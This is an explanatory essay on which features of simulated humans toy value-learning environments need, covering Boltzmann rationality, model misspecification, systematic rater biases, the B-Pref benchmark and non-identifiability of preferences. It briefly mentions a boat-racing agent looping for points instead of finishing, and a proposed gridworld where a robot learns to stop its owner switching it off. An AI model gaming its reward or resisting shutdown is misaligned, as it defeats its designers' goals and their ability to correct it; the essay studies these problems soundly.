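# Which features of human behaviour a toy value-learning environment needs for its findings to transfer

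## What is a toy value-learning environment, and what does it mean for its findings to transfer?

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. The field exists because people are bad at writing down their goals. Programmers usually give an AI a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome or action is, but hand-written reward functions tend to leave something out. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which found a loop where it could keep raising its score by collecting power-ups forever and never finished the race. A value learner instead gets its reward function by watching what people do or by asking them.

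Testing such a learner on real people is slow and expensive. Worse, if the learner infers that someone cares twice as much about safety as about speed, researchers have no correct answer to check this against. So they do much of their testing in toy environments, which are small simulated worlds where a program, called the simulated human, takes the person's place. The experimenter gives this program a true reward, lets it produce feedback, and scores the learner by how close its estimate comes to the true reward. Whether the score means anything outside the toy environment depends on how far the simulated human resembles people in the respects that matter, and it is not obvious which respects those are.

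### A robot, a rug and a door

The simplest toy environments are gridworlds, floors of square tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. Suppose a robot in a gridworld must carry a box to a door. It earns 10 points for delivering the box, loses 1 for each step, and loses another 3 for stepping on a white rug. Route A goes around the rug in eight steps and earns 2 points. Route B takes six steps, one of them on the rug, and earns 1. The robot's designer has told it about the points for delivery and steps but not about the rug, so the robot shows the simulated human both routes and asks for a comparison, which is a judgment of which route is better.

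To get from answers to rewards, the learner needs a human model, a rule that says what feedback a person with a given reward function would produce. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with reward. For two options it reads:

P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two routes, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the person chooses route A with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5.

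The learner uses this formula in reverse, to infer what the person values from what they choose. Suppose it starts out giving equal odds to two hypotheses, that the rug costs 3 points or that it costs nothing, in which case route B is worth 4. At β = 1, the person would pick A 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. A single choice of A raises the learner's confidence that the rug matters from 50% to 86%. If the person picks A in seven out of ten choices, the odds are about 9,300 to 1 that the rug matters.

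Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the formula the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. Pitis proves that the formula follows from a short set of axioms. The central one requires that a chooser's relative preference between two options not depend on what other options are available. This requirement is unrealistic when options are near-duplicates. If a mirror-image detour, also worth 2 points, is added to the rug world, then at β = 1 the formula lowers the chance that the person takes the shortcut from 27% to 16%, although nothing the person cares about has changed. The problem cannot arise with only two options, so it affects demonstrations (where the person picks one path out of many) but not comparisons. The axioms prescribe how an artificial agent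 should choose. They are not evidence that people choose this way, and much of the evidence on people suggests that they don't. According to Laidlaw and Dragan, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, the formula's practical strength is that it predicts well in new environments without much data when people are close to optimal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on a reward learned from people's judgements, uses the same formula. *FLoRA* (2025), a method for robots, describes the standard procedure. People compare two short clips of behaviour and mark one as better or the two as equal. A neural network learns to predict those marks, and its output stands in for the unknown true reward. Reinforcement learning then trains the AI to maximise this learned reward. The two-option version of the Boltzmann formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model,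 usually relates the network's outputs to people's marks.

Findings from toy environments have to transfer to the feedback developers now collect, which has become more varied than a person choosing between two clips. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines annotators' comparisons with their reasons for them. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions for a racing game from a description of the task. A second model then compares the driving of every pair of resulting agents, and a human comments only on the winner. Language model developers also write rubrics or lists of principles and have another model grade answers against them. In all of these cases the values still come from people, but sometimes through one or two intermediate steps.

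### Two human models in every experiment

Every toy experiment contains two human models that are useful to distinguish. The simulated human generates the feedback, and the learner uses the assumed model to interpret it. In the rug example, both were the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so the learner was inverting the exact process that had produced the answers, and its success was unsurprising.

If the learner stays the same but the simulated human judges the routes from a camera angle that hides the rug, the human sees only that one route is shorter. It therefore values A at 2 and B at 4 and picks A about 12% of the time. Over ten questions it might pick A once. The learner still assumes the human sees everything, so it ends up at odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the human does not care about the rug, and more questions make it more certain. An error like this, which points in a predictable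 direction and does not average out with more data, is a systematic bias. The difference between the assumed model and whatever produced the feedback is misspecification. An experimenter who tested only a simulated human that matched the learner's assumptions would have missed this failure.

Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from indirect measurements call the matched test, in which the same model is used to simulate the data and to invert it, an "inverse crime". Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, traces the phrase to the mathematicians Colton and Kress. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on methods that map electrical conductivity inside an object, describes researchers who run this kind of test and find "to one's delight" that they recover the answer fairly well. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that this leads to overconfidence, and that simulating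 the data on a different grid is not enough, because the noise and physics should also differ from the solver's assumptions.

*AdjointFlow* (2026), a method for problems such as seismic imaging, trains on data from one numerical scheme and tests on data from coarser ones, while the underlying physics stays the same. The equivalent in value learning would be to generate answers with β = 2, let the learner assume β = 1, and conclude that the method is robust. That test is better than none, but it doesn't check the assumption most likely to be wrong, which is that people's errors are random at all.

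Wirgin thinks the inverse crime can be useful, and the argument also applies to value learning. A matched test rules out misspecification, so it can expose ambiguity in the data themselves. In one of Wirgin's examples, a wave bounces off a mirror and the solver must work out where the mirror is. Even with a perfect model, the solver finds infinitely many positions that fit, and it needs a second measurement at another frequency to identify the right one. The rug world has a similar ambiguity. A person with β = 2 and rewards of 2 and 1 gives exactly the same answers as a person with β = 1 and rewards of 4 and 2, so no number of comparisons can show whether someone chooses more carefully or cares more about the outcome.

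Wirgin's other argument is less persuasive. Fitting a straight line to data from a slightly curved rule gives a wrong estimate even without noise. If the curved term's coefficient is half the linear term's and the true value is 0.4, the solver returns 0.48, an error of 20%. Wirgin takes this as a reason not to deliberately use different models to generate and fit the data. But, as Wirgin also says, the rule that produced real data is unknown. A value learner that meets real people will always face some mismatch, so its designer needs to know how large the resulting error can be.

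Some value-learning experiments already mismatch the two models deliberately. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) has a robot help a person who is still learning which of several slot machines pays best. The study trained a robot for each of several simulated humans and then tested every robot with every human. A robot with the wrong model sometimes failed to help. A robot that expected a person to pick the best-looking machine most of the time and a random one otherwise helped all the imperfect learners, while one trained to assist a mathematically optimal strategy made things worse in every case. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) tested similar mismatches in driving, with simulated drivers who could not see cars outside a 45-degree cone, who planned only one step ahead, or who could react only half as strongly as the learner assumed.

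In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), a gridworld study with 150 runs for each kind of mismatch, an observer with the wrong model of how the person learns barely raised its probability for the true reward above 4%. There are many other ways to model the person wrongly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two of them: misjudging which options the person was choosing among, and mistaking someone who is simply doing the task for someone who is teaching it. However, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found in its experiments that the learner's error tends to shrink as its assumed model gets closer to real behaviour.

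### What it means for a finding to transfer

A finding transfers if it remains true when real people give the feedback. But toy experiments produce claims that vary widely in strength, and a simulated human that is good enough for one claim can be useless for another.

The most modest claim is that a method fails. The camera example shows that a learner which assumes a fully informed person can become certain of something false. For this finding to transfer, the simulated human needs only one flaw that real people also have in the situation where the method will be used. The simulation can otherwise be crude.

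A claim that one method beats another transfers only if the ranking of the methods stays the same. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) defends its own inverse crime (testing a method on data simulated with the same model the method assumes) on these grounds. It argues that changing the simulator may lower picture quality but should not change the order of the methods, and the order did hold when the experimenters varied the strength of the blur in their test images. Replacing a formula for human behaviour with real people is a bigger change than varying the blur. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), the overall ranking of learners with actual humans did not match the one the theory predicted.

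Claims about the size of an effect, such as that a method needs 40% fewer answers or that a bias lowers the reward by a tenth, are the most demanding because the simulated human must have the right features in the right amounts. Such numbers can be very sensitive to noise alone. The learner in the example needs about five answers on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the rug matters if β is 1, and around 400 if β is 0.1. An answer count from a toy environment is therefore worth quoting only if its β comes from data on people.

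This suggests testing any feature of a simulated human by running the experiment with and without it. The feature is needed if leaving it out changes the conclusion. In the example, the hidden rug is needed because the learner succeeds without it and fails with it. A learner with the correct human model eventually discovers the rug's penalty at any β above zero, so random error isn't needed to find out whether that happens, but it is needed to find out how many answers it takes. The required features therefore depend on the conclusion being tested, and no single list of them can hold for every experiment.

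The test can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, a person's inability to see the rug and a robot's inability to ask about it each do little harm unless they occur together. Removing one feature at a time from a simulated human that has both will reveal this, but adding one at a time to a bare Boltzmann chooser will not. The test also cannot show whether people have a feature in the first place, which requires data on people.

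### The 2022 exchange on gridworlds

In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people informally discuss AI safety, an engineer named Ram Rachum proposed building a gridworld in which a coffee-making robot learns to stop its owner from switching it off. Charlie Steiner advised against it, arguing that gridworlds capture the essence of the problem but not of the solution, because they have no room for rich human feedback or rich models of the world. In *All of Ram Rachum's Comments + Replies*, Rachum asked whether the richness that mattered was three dimensions, continuous movement, more game mechanics or something else. Steiner replied that the toy should support nontrivial modelling of the human. His rule of thumb was that if Boltzmann rationality does not "quickly crash and burn" in a toy, the toy is probably too simple to teach us anything about more complicated human models.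 By this standard, a 3D world that displays the score on screen might be too simple, while a gridworld might be complex enough.

For comparing human models, it seems right to require a toy environment in which assuming Boltzmann rationality fails. If a learner that assumes it already recovers the true reward, a more sophisticated model cannot do better, and the toy cannot rank the two. But the failure also has to come from something people do. A simulated human scripted to always prefer the worse route would make Boltzmann rationality fail, but we would learn nothing from this because nobody behaves like that. A toy where Boltzmann rationality works is still adequate for some other questions, such as whether comparisons can determine the scale of a reward at all.

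A commenter in the same discussion raised the opposite objection, that a sound method should scale down. If a method definitely fails in a gridworld, the commenter argued, nobody can trust it in anything larger, just as a reinforcement learning algorithm that cannot solve a gridworld does not work. Another commenter was less sure, because a person in a gridworld has very few ways to indicate what they want, and perhaps a real solution requires at least a rich channel between the person and the AI. The capacity of that channel is called feedback bandwidth, which is how much information about the reward a person can convey, per answer and in total.

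Steiner's claim that passing an easy test proves little is compatible with the commenter's scaling-down claim that failing one proves a lot. But failure in a toy environment counts against a method only if the environment meets the method's stated requirements. For example, if a learner is built to use spoken explanations and the simulated human can only press left or right, the learner's failure is not evidence against its method.

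A gridworld limits the robot's movements but need not limit the person's words, which weakens the appeal to a rich channel. An experimenter can have a simulated human write a paragraph about a rug. If bandwidth matters, that is a reason to add it to the toy environment and see what changes, which is the leave-one-out test again. A richer channel also doesn't always help. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports a blind trial with three annotators in which adding stated reasons to plain comparisons raised the share of choices in the method's favour from 33% to 65% in one setting. Comparisons with an ordinary regularisation term (a standard guard against overfitting) and no reasons reached 68%. Three annotators are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that more information per answer must be what was missing.

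### A crowded mind and a crowded world

The two obvious ways to make a toy environment richer are to complicate the simulated human and to complicate the world. Each has a well-developed example.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on value learning, designed a toy environment that gives the agent a more complicated mind. The agent whose preferences we want to know is a robot in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins, and it has a thousand time steps to sort "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes). It has many partial preferences rather than a single reward function. For example, it prefers a rube in the rube bin to a rube on the floor. Each preference has an average weight and a spread, because the robot answers the same question a little differently when the wording changes. A formula then combines the preferences into one utility function, which serves here as the reward function.

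The formula for merging the robot's preferences gives bleggs a positive value at some spots on the conveyor belt. This makes no sense, because the robot has no preference that connects a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else. Armstrong fixes this with preferences about preferences, one of which deletes the belt terms. Armstrong then adds a second robot, whose score the first prefers to match, and purple objects that are neither blegg nor rube.

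Unlike the rug world, this toy allows for the possibility that a person may not have a consistent set of values to discover. Without a true reward, there is nothing to score a learner against, so Armstrong can judge the output only by whether it looks sensible. The toy is also more a worked calculation than an experiment, because no learner runs. Armstrong supplies the weights by hand and assumes that machine learning would separate real differences from accidents of wording. One reader also pointed out that people have systematic trouble answering surveys and do not notice it. For instance, they struggle to keep to one scale when some things matter a thousand times more than others. A robot whose answers vary only at random around its real preferences does not make such systematic errors.

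The BASALT competition, by contrast, has a complicated world, the video game Minecraft, and no simulated human. It sets four tasks in plain English: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of village animals, and build a house that matches the village. None of the tasks has a reward function. Instead, human judges watch videos of two agents and say which did better, and a rating system turns thousands of these judgments into scores.

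Shah and colleagues' case for this design is also a criticism of the usual toy environments, which often reveal the goal themselves. In many Atari games an agent that plays badly dies, so agents driven only by curiosity score well without ever seeing a reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a learner that received a constant reward still reached about a third of expert performance, because staying upright is most of the task. A value learner could do well on such a benchmark without learning anything about what people want. *BEDD* (2023), which released BASALT's data, likewise says that in most benchmarks for human feedback, the feedback is not critical for identifying the task.

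Relying on human judges also caused problems. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the top three teams finished so close together that a second round of judging might have reordered them. In 2021, the judges called 80% of the pairs a draw. The next year's figure was 27 to 44%, depending on the task, but Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that the drop may be due to a switch from hired contractors to crowd workers. The 2022 results did show a clear gap between the best team and people. On a scale where a random agent scored −1.35, the best team averaged 0.73 and two human experts averaged 2.17 and 2.43. The winners relied partly on hand-written scripts. The benchmark is still in use, and *Self-Improving Video-to-Action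 Models* (2026) claims the first successes on the waterfall task from learned behaviour alone.

BASALT has no true reward, so nobody can tell whether a method did badly because it misread its feedback or because it correctly read misleading feedback. The scores also don't reflect anything the judges consistently overlook, so the camera that hid the rug would go unnoticed. The proposal accepts this on the grounds that participants should be aiming at the judges' verdicts anyway.

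One 2021 entry tried a scripted teacher, a simulated human that computes its answers by a fixed formula, in this setting with real judges. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, had no time to collect human comparisons, so it wrote rules to produce them. The rules always ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent and the agent's clips above random play, and they ranked later moments in an episode above earlier ones. The team's reward model learned to predict these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, a good result by the usual standards of a toy experiment. But training on the learned reward made no visible difference to what the agent did, and the team left it out of its final entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the rules distinguished good play from bad but may have carried too little information about what the task was.

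## Is random error enough, or must the simulated human err in systematic ways?

People have limited time, attention and memory, so they rely on shortcuts to pursue their goals. The Boltzmann formula reduces this bounded rationality to random error. As the rug world showed, random error only delays a learner that allows for it. Testing whether a method ends up with the right values therefore requires a simulated human whose errors are biased in one direction.

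### Why noise averages out and bias does not

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) opens with a famous systematic error, the Linda problem. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Since most people make the same mistake, polling more of them would not correct the majority answer.

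In the rug world, route A is worth 2 and route B is worth 4 minus c, the penalty for stepping on the rug. Suppose the learner knows everything except c, and correctly assumes β = 1. Under the Boltzmann formula, the logarithm of the odds that the person picks A equals r(A) − r(B), which here is c − 2. The learner can therefore estimate c by converting the share of times the person picks A into log-odds and adding 2. If the true penalty is 3, the person picks A 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1 and the estimate converges to 3. Its standard error is about 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000.

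Now suppose the rug's cost is a cleaning bill that arrives next month, and the person short-sightedly gives it only a third of its proper weight. They act as if c were 1 and pick A 27% of the time. The learner's estimate settles on 1, with the same standard errors as before, so more answers only narrow the estimate around the wrong number. A learner whose model of the person included the short-sightedness would multiply that estimate by three and recover the right cost.

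### An agent that no reward function can explain

A short-sighted person still ranks the two routes consistently. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) proposes a simulated human that may have no consistent ranking. This agent has three separate rankings of the possible outcomes. If one option beats all the others on at least two of the rankings, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it picks at random.

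Suppose the rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The agent chooses A over B because two of the three rankings put A above B. It likewise chooses B over C, and C over A. When it is offered all three at once, it is deadlocked and picks at random.

No reward function with Boltzmann noise can produce these choices of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the formula, a person picks A over B more than half the time only if r(A) > r(B), whatever the value of β. The agent's choices would therefore need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Setting β to zero avoids the contradiction, but it makes both options in every pair equally likely, and this agent always favours one of them.

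A Boltzmann learner will still return an answer, which depends on the pairs it queries. If it queries all three pairs equally often, its best fit gives A, B and C the same reward, as it would for someone who didn't care which they got. If it never queries C against A, the choices it observes match those of a perfectly consistent person whose favourite is A.

Since the agent has no true reward, the post suggests a minimum standard for the learner, which is that it should not bring about Y when it could have brought about X if all three rankings put X above Y. A Boltzmann learner can fail even this standard. For example, if an option D is added just below B in every ranking, the agent takes A over B, C over A and D over C. The order D > C > A > B fits all three answers, so the learner will choose D over B even though every ranking puts B above D.

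Changing the shape of the noise would not help. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that standard models that add random noise to a fixed score all obey a stricter rule. If someone picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, they must pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. The same study found cycles in language models' choices that sampling noise could not explain, and predicted the choices better by assuming several hidden rankings. A chooser with several hidden rankings looks a lot like orthonormal's agent, although this evidence is about language models, not people.

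*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles in people's preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons, such as price in one choice and comfort in the next. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) adds that people may reverse an earlier preference during a long series of judgments, and that researchers often attribute these reversals to noise without investigating them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a group can also produce a cycle when every member is consistent.

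*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models for language models, acknowledges that human preferences are often cyclic but uses the Bradley-Terry model anyway, as a smooth approximation. Its pipeline corrects or downweights answers that form cycles if they contradict a trusted reward model. This is sensible if the cycles are mistakes, but it discards information if they reflect conflicting values.

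The three-ranking agent is useful for showing that a method can fail, but much less useful for estimating how often it would, because that requires knowing how often real people's choices form cycles. The agent is also far simpler than a person. orthonormal notes that we cannot assume real people act to maximise their own sense of what is desirable, or that this sense accounts for everything important they have observed.

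### Biases made by altering a planner

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) set out to cover many kinds of error systematically. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation by which a rational agent plans. For each action, the agent lists the possible outcomes and values each one as the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, discounted slightly because it lies in the future. It then averages these values, weighted by their probabilities. The highest average among the actions becomes the value of the current situation, and the agent repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Altering one part of this calculation gives a planner with one particular bias.

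| Part altered | Alteration | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | A Boltzmann choice replaces the best action | Random slips, which become rarer as more is at stake |
| Transition probabilities | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are (illusion of control), or good or bad outcomes seem more likely (optimism, pessimism) | Takes risks, or avoids them, on false odds |
| Reward | Large gains and losses shrink towards small ones, and losses carry a separate weight (prospect bias) | At high weights, cares mainly about avoiding losses |
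| Sum | The largest single reward counts in place of the total (extremal bias) | Seeks one intense moment and ignores how long things last |
| Discount | Later rewards count for less, or for nothing beyond a fixed number of steps (myopia) | Settles for whatever is close |

Each bias has a setting for its strength. For the illusion of control, the planner raises every probability to the power n and rescales them to sum to one. At n = 2, the planner treats an 80% chance of success as 94%.

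Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a volunteer. Their main experiment used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each state's reward could take four values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Its score improved with the probability it gave to the true reward function.

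A learner that knew the person's bias and had enough behaviour to watch could infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This held for at least one strength of every bias type except prospect bias, but many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. With each bias at its best strength, optimism helped most, followed by a distortion of the odds with n = 0.1. The study classes this distortion as an illusion of control, but it is the reverse, because such a person acts as if every possible outcome were almost equally likely.

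A bias helps an observer when it makes behaviour vary more with what the person wants. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the rewarded action, so an observer learns nothing about the size of θ. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out θ.

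The same thing happened in a 5-by-5 gridworld with slippery ice, holes and two rewards. A rational planner always detoured around a hole to reach the larger reward. A planner that looked only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward whenever it was worth anything, so an observer could tell from its behaviour whether the smaller reward had any value.

In the driving task, a simulated driver had to merge between two cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the learner typically assigned the true weight a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to 50%. A perfectly rational simulated human is therefore not always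 the easiest to learn from, and a method that does badly with one might do better with people.

The results were much worse when the learner didn't know about the bias. Chan and colleagues had it assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 while watching biased people, and this did more damage than any difference between biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the evidence and keep its prior beliefs. In the gridworld, for example, a planner who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other one is out of range. The learner assumes the planner weighed both rewards and concludes that the far one can't be worth much more.

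A rough idea of the bias was often enough. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann learner, as did one that mistook a short planning horizon for a steep discount, or the reverse. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one takes a precise model of the bias, and the study tested none of this on real people.

### Can the right β make up for a bias?

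Most researchers have kept the Boltzmann model regardless. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections all as Boltzmann choices, and their analysis lets β go to infinity, so the person never errs. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that human models should instead vary with the person, the context and the stage of the interaction. They also give the main reason researchers use simple human models, which is that they make learning tractable. It would therefore be convenient if a learner could keep the formula and just choose β well.

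Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this in gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. One learner assumed that the simulated person's rationality level, β, was 1. A second learner first estimated β from the person's feedback about rewards it already knew. When the simulated person was very noisy, the second learner did much better.

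Overestimating people's reliability also did a lot of harm, while underestimating it did little. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains a best explanation of their choices at any β. But each mistake counts against the true reward, and the penalty grows exponentially with the assumed β. In the rug world, under the true reward, a single mistaken choice of route B has a probability of 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. Some of the damage that Chan and colleagues found may therefore come from their learner's high β of 10.

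Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people biases from Chan, Critch and Dragan's set. Estimating β reduced the harm from myopia and extremal bias but not from optimism, and a large gap often remained between a learner that estimated β and one that knew the bias. Optimistic people looked reliable under some rewards and unreliable under others, so a β estimated on one task didn't carry over to another. At extreme levels of optimism, all the rewards the researchers tried fitted the behaviour about equally badly.

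The study also included seven real people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by making the controls slippery. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Seven people is a very small sample, though, and because the researchers assigned the rewards, the experiment captures mistakes in carrying out a known goal but would miss mistakes people make in judging what they want.

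Horter and colleagues give the clearest case of a bias that no fixed β can correct. Using a large set of questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, they simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. A language model that chose correctly 42.4% of the time before training did so only 1.8% of the time after training on these labels with β = 1. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better. A lower β makes the learner treat annotators as less reliable, but the biased answer still wins most of its comparisons and so earns the higher reward. When the simulated annotators split evenly between biased and correct answers, the trained model got 47.9% right, because the labels no longer favoured the biased answer.

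Their remedy was to give each answer its own β. A second language model, the judge, estimated how likely it was that the annotator's choice reflected a cognitive bias, and choices it rated as probably biased got a β near zero. With the same three-to-one labels, accuracy rose to 67.6%. The gain depended on how well the judge recognised the bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge detected more than 85% of the time, and was at most one point for the four where the judge was close to guessing. As in Chan and colleagues' worlds, the learner needed rough information about how the person erred. These questions had correct answers, though, and biased answers to questions about values would be harder to define.

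### B-Pref's six teachers

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to build human error into a benchmark. It provides six scripted teachers that each compare short clips of a simulated robot.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, then flips 10% of its answers at random |
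| Skip | Answers like Oracle, but declines when both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Answers like Oracle, but calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the end of the clip dominates |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the robot improves. The four tasks are making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot walk, having a robot arm press a button, and having it sweep an object into a target. Lee and colleagues ran two leading algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, ten times with each teacher. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, Skip and Equal beat Oracle, so a teacher who declines to answer some questions can be more useful than one who always answers correctly.

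So random error can do real harm when the number of answers is limited, as it was here. Mistake's errors also don't fit the algorithms' model of human error. Both algorithms use the Boltzmann formula, which at β = 1 predicts that people will get a comparison wrong about once in 22,000 times if one clip is worth 10 points more. Mistake gets it wrong once in ten. With unlimited answers about one pair of clips, a Boltzmann learner would still learn which is better, but it would estimate the difference at 2.2 points however large it really was.

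The benchmark covers systematic error much less. Its Stoc and Mistake teachers err at random, Skip and Equal withhold judgments, and only Myopic has a consistent bias. Even that bias may be fairly harmless in the walking tasks. Myopic gives about two-thirds of its weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip, but a robot that is walking well at the end of a clip was probably walking well at the start. In a task where the damage happens early, like stepping on a rug on the way to a door, Myopic's judgments could be badly wrong.

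Lee and colleagues changed one trait of their simulated teachers at a time to isolate its effect, and they acknowledge that each teacher alone may not be much like a person. Their code allows traits to be combined, which matters because real annotators can be tired, forgetful and indecisive at once. Lindner and El-Assady call the benchmark a promising step but object that its teachers are based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases.

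### Which biases occur in real feedback

There are many candidates for systematic error. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists biases, mostly drawn from general psychology, that could affect the people who rate AI answers. They include giving extra weight to what comes first or last, a tendency to agree, risk aversion, myopia and perhaps a preference for longer answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction even if they never talk to each other, and proposes auditing for this.

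Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets of real ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although the requests differed only in wording. Across prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, one pair of ratings in six differed by more than 30 points.

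Inconsistency alone could still be noise, but the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters also scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, which suggests a systematic difference. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and high scores, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out highly inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

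They consider the objection that a richer noise model could account for all of this, and reply that a person with no opinion needs different treatment from a person whose opinion depends on the wording. The second case seems more important for a toy environment. If a simulated rater has no opinion and answers at random, a Boltzmann learner will infer that the rater is indifferent, which is roughly correct. If the rater reliably scores technical-sounding requests as safer, the learner will infer that the rater values technical language, and collecting more ratings will not correct the mistake.

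## How accurate must the human model be for the right values to be learned?

No model of a person will be exactly right. If small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the inferred values, researchers can expect steady progress as they improve their models. But if small errors can cause large ones, a learner that passes every test in a toy environment could still fail with real people. Theorists have proved results of both kinds. Which kind applies depends on assumptions that an experimenter can easily build into a toy environment without noticing.

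### One choice, three explanations

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee every morning. The obvious explanation is that they prefer tea and choose what they prefer. They could also prefer coffee and reliably choose the drink they like less, or have no preference and pick tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching them for another year would not show which is right. A robot serving this person should bring tea in the first case, coffee in the second and whichever is cheaper in the third.

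Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. More data would not help, since their proof already gives the learner the person's behaviour in every situation. Whatever the AI then does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half of the worst loss possible.

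The Boltzmann formula has the same problem, because β and the rewards enter it only as a product. As in the rug world, choices can't distinguish a more careful person from one who cares more about the outcome. That ambiguity is fairly harmless, since both people prefer route A. But β = −1 with rewards of −2 for route A and −1 for route B gives the same choice probabilities as β = 1 with rewards of 2 and 1, and it describes someone who prefers route B but usually takes route A. Researchers exclude this person by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible, though no record of choices could support it.

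Preferring the simplest explanation gives a learner little basis for rejecting the coffee lover who always drinks tea, even though that explanation seems far-fetched. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. By that measure, "likes tea, picks the best" and "likes coffee, picks the worst" are almost equally simple, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols.

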